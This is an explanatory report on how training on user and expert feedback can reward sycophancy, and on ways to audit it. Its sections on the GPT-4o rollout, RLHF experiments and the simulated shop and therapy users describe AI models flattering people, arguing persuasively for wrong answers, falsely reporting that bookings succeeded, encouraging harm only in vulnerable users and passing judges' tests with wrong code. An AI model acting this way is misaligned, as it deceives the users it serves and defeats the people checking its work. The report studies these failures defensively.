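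The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

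OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Three days later it called the release a mistake and promised to change how it approves launches. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release based on testers' impressions, even if the A/B results look good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more influence and let volunteers try some versions early.

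The episode shows that favourable user ratings can hide a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that experts should generally count for more than novices. The testers were experts on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is different from being experts on psychology or on what users need. Ordinary users also helped to reveal the problem after a few days with the new version, so how long people use a model before judging it may matter more than whether they are experts.

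The case also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and described user feedback only as a likely contributor. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

A single case also can't show how often testers raise false alarms. The newsletter Interconnects points out that a company may check hundreds of signals before a release, and that trusting a feeling over all of them seems risky. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 23%. That would justify a delay to investigate, but the update would probably still be sound.

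### Whether people prefer flattery

The users who liked the update in testing were probably typical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 people, in which some participants got replies that took their side and others got replies that didn't. In both experiments, people rated the replies that took their side about 9% higher for quality and trusted the model more. When participants discussed a real conflict of their own, those replies raised their ratings of how right they had been by 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%.

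Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In separate tests, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. But participants rated the accurate version only 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering. Extra flattery didn't earn better ratings than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users a great deal. Because the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, the study doesn't show people choosing wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so participants may have disliked that more than its disagreement.

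Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels. Although all three had the same instructions about tone, 54.6% of people still picked the flattering one when asked which they would most like to continue with, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Their usual reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

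This looks like a real preference, but it may have a downside. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to the flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They still rated their conversations with the model more highly throughout. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, because users can stay satisfied with a chatbot while becoming less satisfied with other parts of their lives.

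### Training that makes wrong answers harder to spot

People can often recognise flattery if they think about it, but training may also produce errors that careful judges miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models of that period in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and 10 students who knew the programming language, who had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. The team already knew which answers were right, and paid judges more for correct verdicts.

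| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after training | All answers that judges got wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgments of the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot site | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

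Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote.

These results matter for weighting because a judge's accuracy depends on the model they are judging. Suppose the readers accept 80% of correct answers from both an older model and a new one, but accept 47% of the older model's wrong answers and 70% of the new one's. Their approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.7 for the older model but only 1.14 for the new one. A developer who tested the judges only on the older model would give their approval of the new one far too much weight.

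The experiment has a serious weakness, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so training could only reward answers for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the second setting with the full text and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the conflict between reward and correctness disappeared.

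They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human judges. The conflict also disappeared when they kept the newer model and cut the text again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that real judges don't have time to check long articles. The point about judges is fair, but a developer who knew that a model couldn't see a text probably wouldn't train it to answer questions about that text. The result is best read as a warning that training can only reward persuasion when neither the model nor the judge has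 the facts.

Later work finds the same split between approval and benefit in simulated shops. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a language model that played the customer and rated each conversation right after it ended. The ratings rose steadily, but the benefit to customers fell below zero, which on the researchers' scale is worse than buying nothing. One trained model told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two products had one, although neither did. When the simulated customer learned the outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, ratings and benefit rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on feedback raised satisfaction while making empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims more common on a shopping test.

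### Harm that affects only a few users

Another weakness of user feedback is that the person rating the reply is also the one talking to the model, so the model may pick up clues about what that person will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, a model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

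The team then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to influence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. It identified the vulnerable users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. If 95% of replies to the other 98% of users are acceptable, but only 45% of replies to the vulnerable 2% are, the overall figure is 94%.

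The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing in safety data improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying and started discouraging users from booking at all.

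All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. Paid annotators are harder to target, since the model usually knows nothing about who will judge it. Local feedback increases the risk, because the ability that lets a model give nurses shorter replies can also let it behave badly with one group while everyone else sees nothing wrong.

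Ratings from real users partly support the concern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the model's advice and often regretted it, so users seem to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm.

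These users chose to give ratings, and the data don't show how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies, so adding other kinds of feedback may remove part of the bias.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

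OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a clear failure of scope. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and it traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the data sets that the company checked, this reward favoured replies with creature words over replies to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

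OpenAI then tracked the habit through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This may be partly because OpenAI reused model-written replies as training data, which would give later models more examples of the habit.

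OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings shaped this reward. A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, but a habit of leaving out medical warnings could spread in the same way. If the ward assistant's maker rewards shorter replies only in hospital conversations, people at home may start getting shorter replies too. The developer has to test whether feedback meant for one setting has changed replies in others, as with written comments that spread past their stated limits.

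### A short audit

A developer could run the following checks on each new version. The figures are invented for the ward assistant.

One check is to compare blind expert ratings with user ratings over time. Pharmacists rate each model version's replies to the same questions without knowing which version wrote them. Having them rate some older replies again shows whether their standards have changed.

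| Version | Replies that users approve | Replies that pharmacists accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% |
| 2 | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 79% | 76% |

With 400 replies per version, the pharmacists' drop from 83% to 76% is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Version 3 has probably become better at pleasing users but worse at answering their questions. The pharmacists should judge accuracy and danger, not overall preference.

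The developer should score the model separately for each group and setting, and sample enough conversations from small groups to judge each group. Often nobody knows in advance which group is at risk, so experts should also read a sample of the highest-rated conversations. Training reinforces these most, and they would include manipulation that works.

The developer can test prompts just outside the intended scope by asking the dosing question as a ward nurse and then as people who resemble one, such as a nurse at home asking about a parent's tablets, a patient reading the ward's screen, or a care-home nurse without a standing order. Suppose that before training, the line about asking a doctor appeared in 90% of replies in every setting. After training, it appears in 10% of replies on the ward and 60% of replies at home. The drop on the ward is intended, but the 30-point drop at home means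 that the ward's feedback has spread.

*Asking users again after a delay.* Two weeks later, the developer should ask a random sample what they did with the tablet and what happened, rather than how satisfied they were. People who came to harm may be less likely to reply. A comparison group that keeps the old version helps separate the model's effect from changes in who uses it. Sharma and colleagues lacked such a group, so they couldn't tell why risky conversations had become more common in their data during 2025.

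Before training on the reward model, the developer should also check it by giving it pairs of replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user and seeing which it scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data leads to a biased reward and then to changes in behaviour. Whatever checks a developer uses, it should decide beforehand which results would stop a release. OpenAI had no rule for choosing between its testers' judgments and its A/B test results when the two conflicted.

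### Answers that experts can't judge unaided

The audit relies on experts recognising bad replies, but they may miss the faults in a long program or a legal argument with hundreds of citations, even when they have plenty of time. A developer can measure how much experts miss by planting errors. Suppose staff hide 40 errors in a set of programs and reviewers find 16 of them, or 40%. If the reviewers also find 12 errors the model made itself, there are probably about 30 such errors. The true number could be much higher, because training on reviewers' approval favours the errors they don't notice.

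If software can determine whether an answer is correct, its result should replace the expert's verdict. The tests need to be thorough. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the team rewarded full correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate and its wrong ones misled judges far less often.

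When software can't test an answer, experts can judge its claims one by one, such as whether a cited court case exists and whether it supports the argument. This is slower, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. An expert who judges each step correctly 98% of the time has about a one in three chance of misjudging at least one step in a chain of 20.

Another model can write a critique that points to specific errors, which an expert can usually confirm more easily than find. But the critic can also invent errors. Planted errors can also show whether reviewers catch more with the critic than without it. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and the expert decides between them. Wen and colleagues mention both methods but note that few studies have tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Missing passages are also a problem in debates, so the judge needs the source,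 or at least quotations that software has checked against it.

Some answers will still be impossible to check in time. Suppose the ward assistant recommends a drug combination that no pharmacist has seen. The pharmacists can check for known interactions and for risks to that patient, but finding none is only weak evidence that the combination works. The developer therefore shouldn't record the recommendation as a correct answer in the training data, and the hospital should treat it as an idea for a clinical trial.
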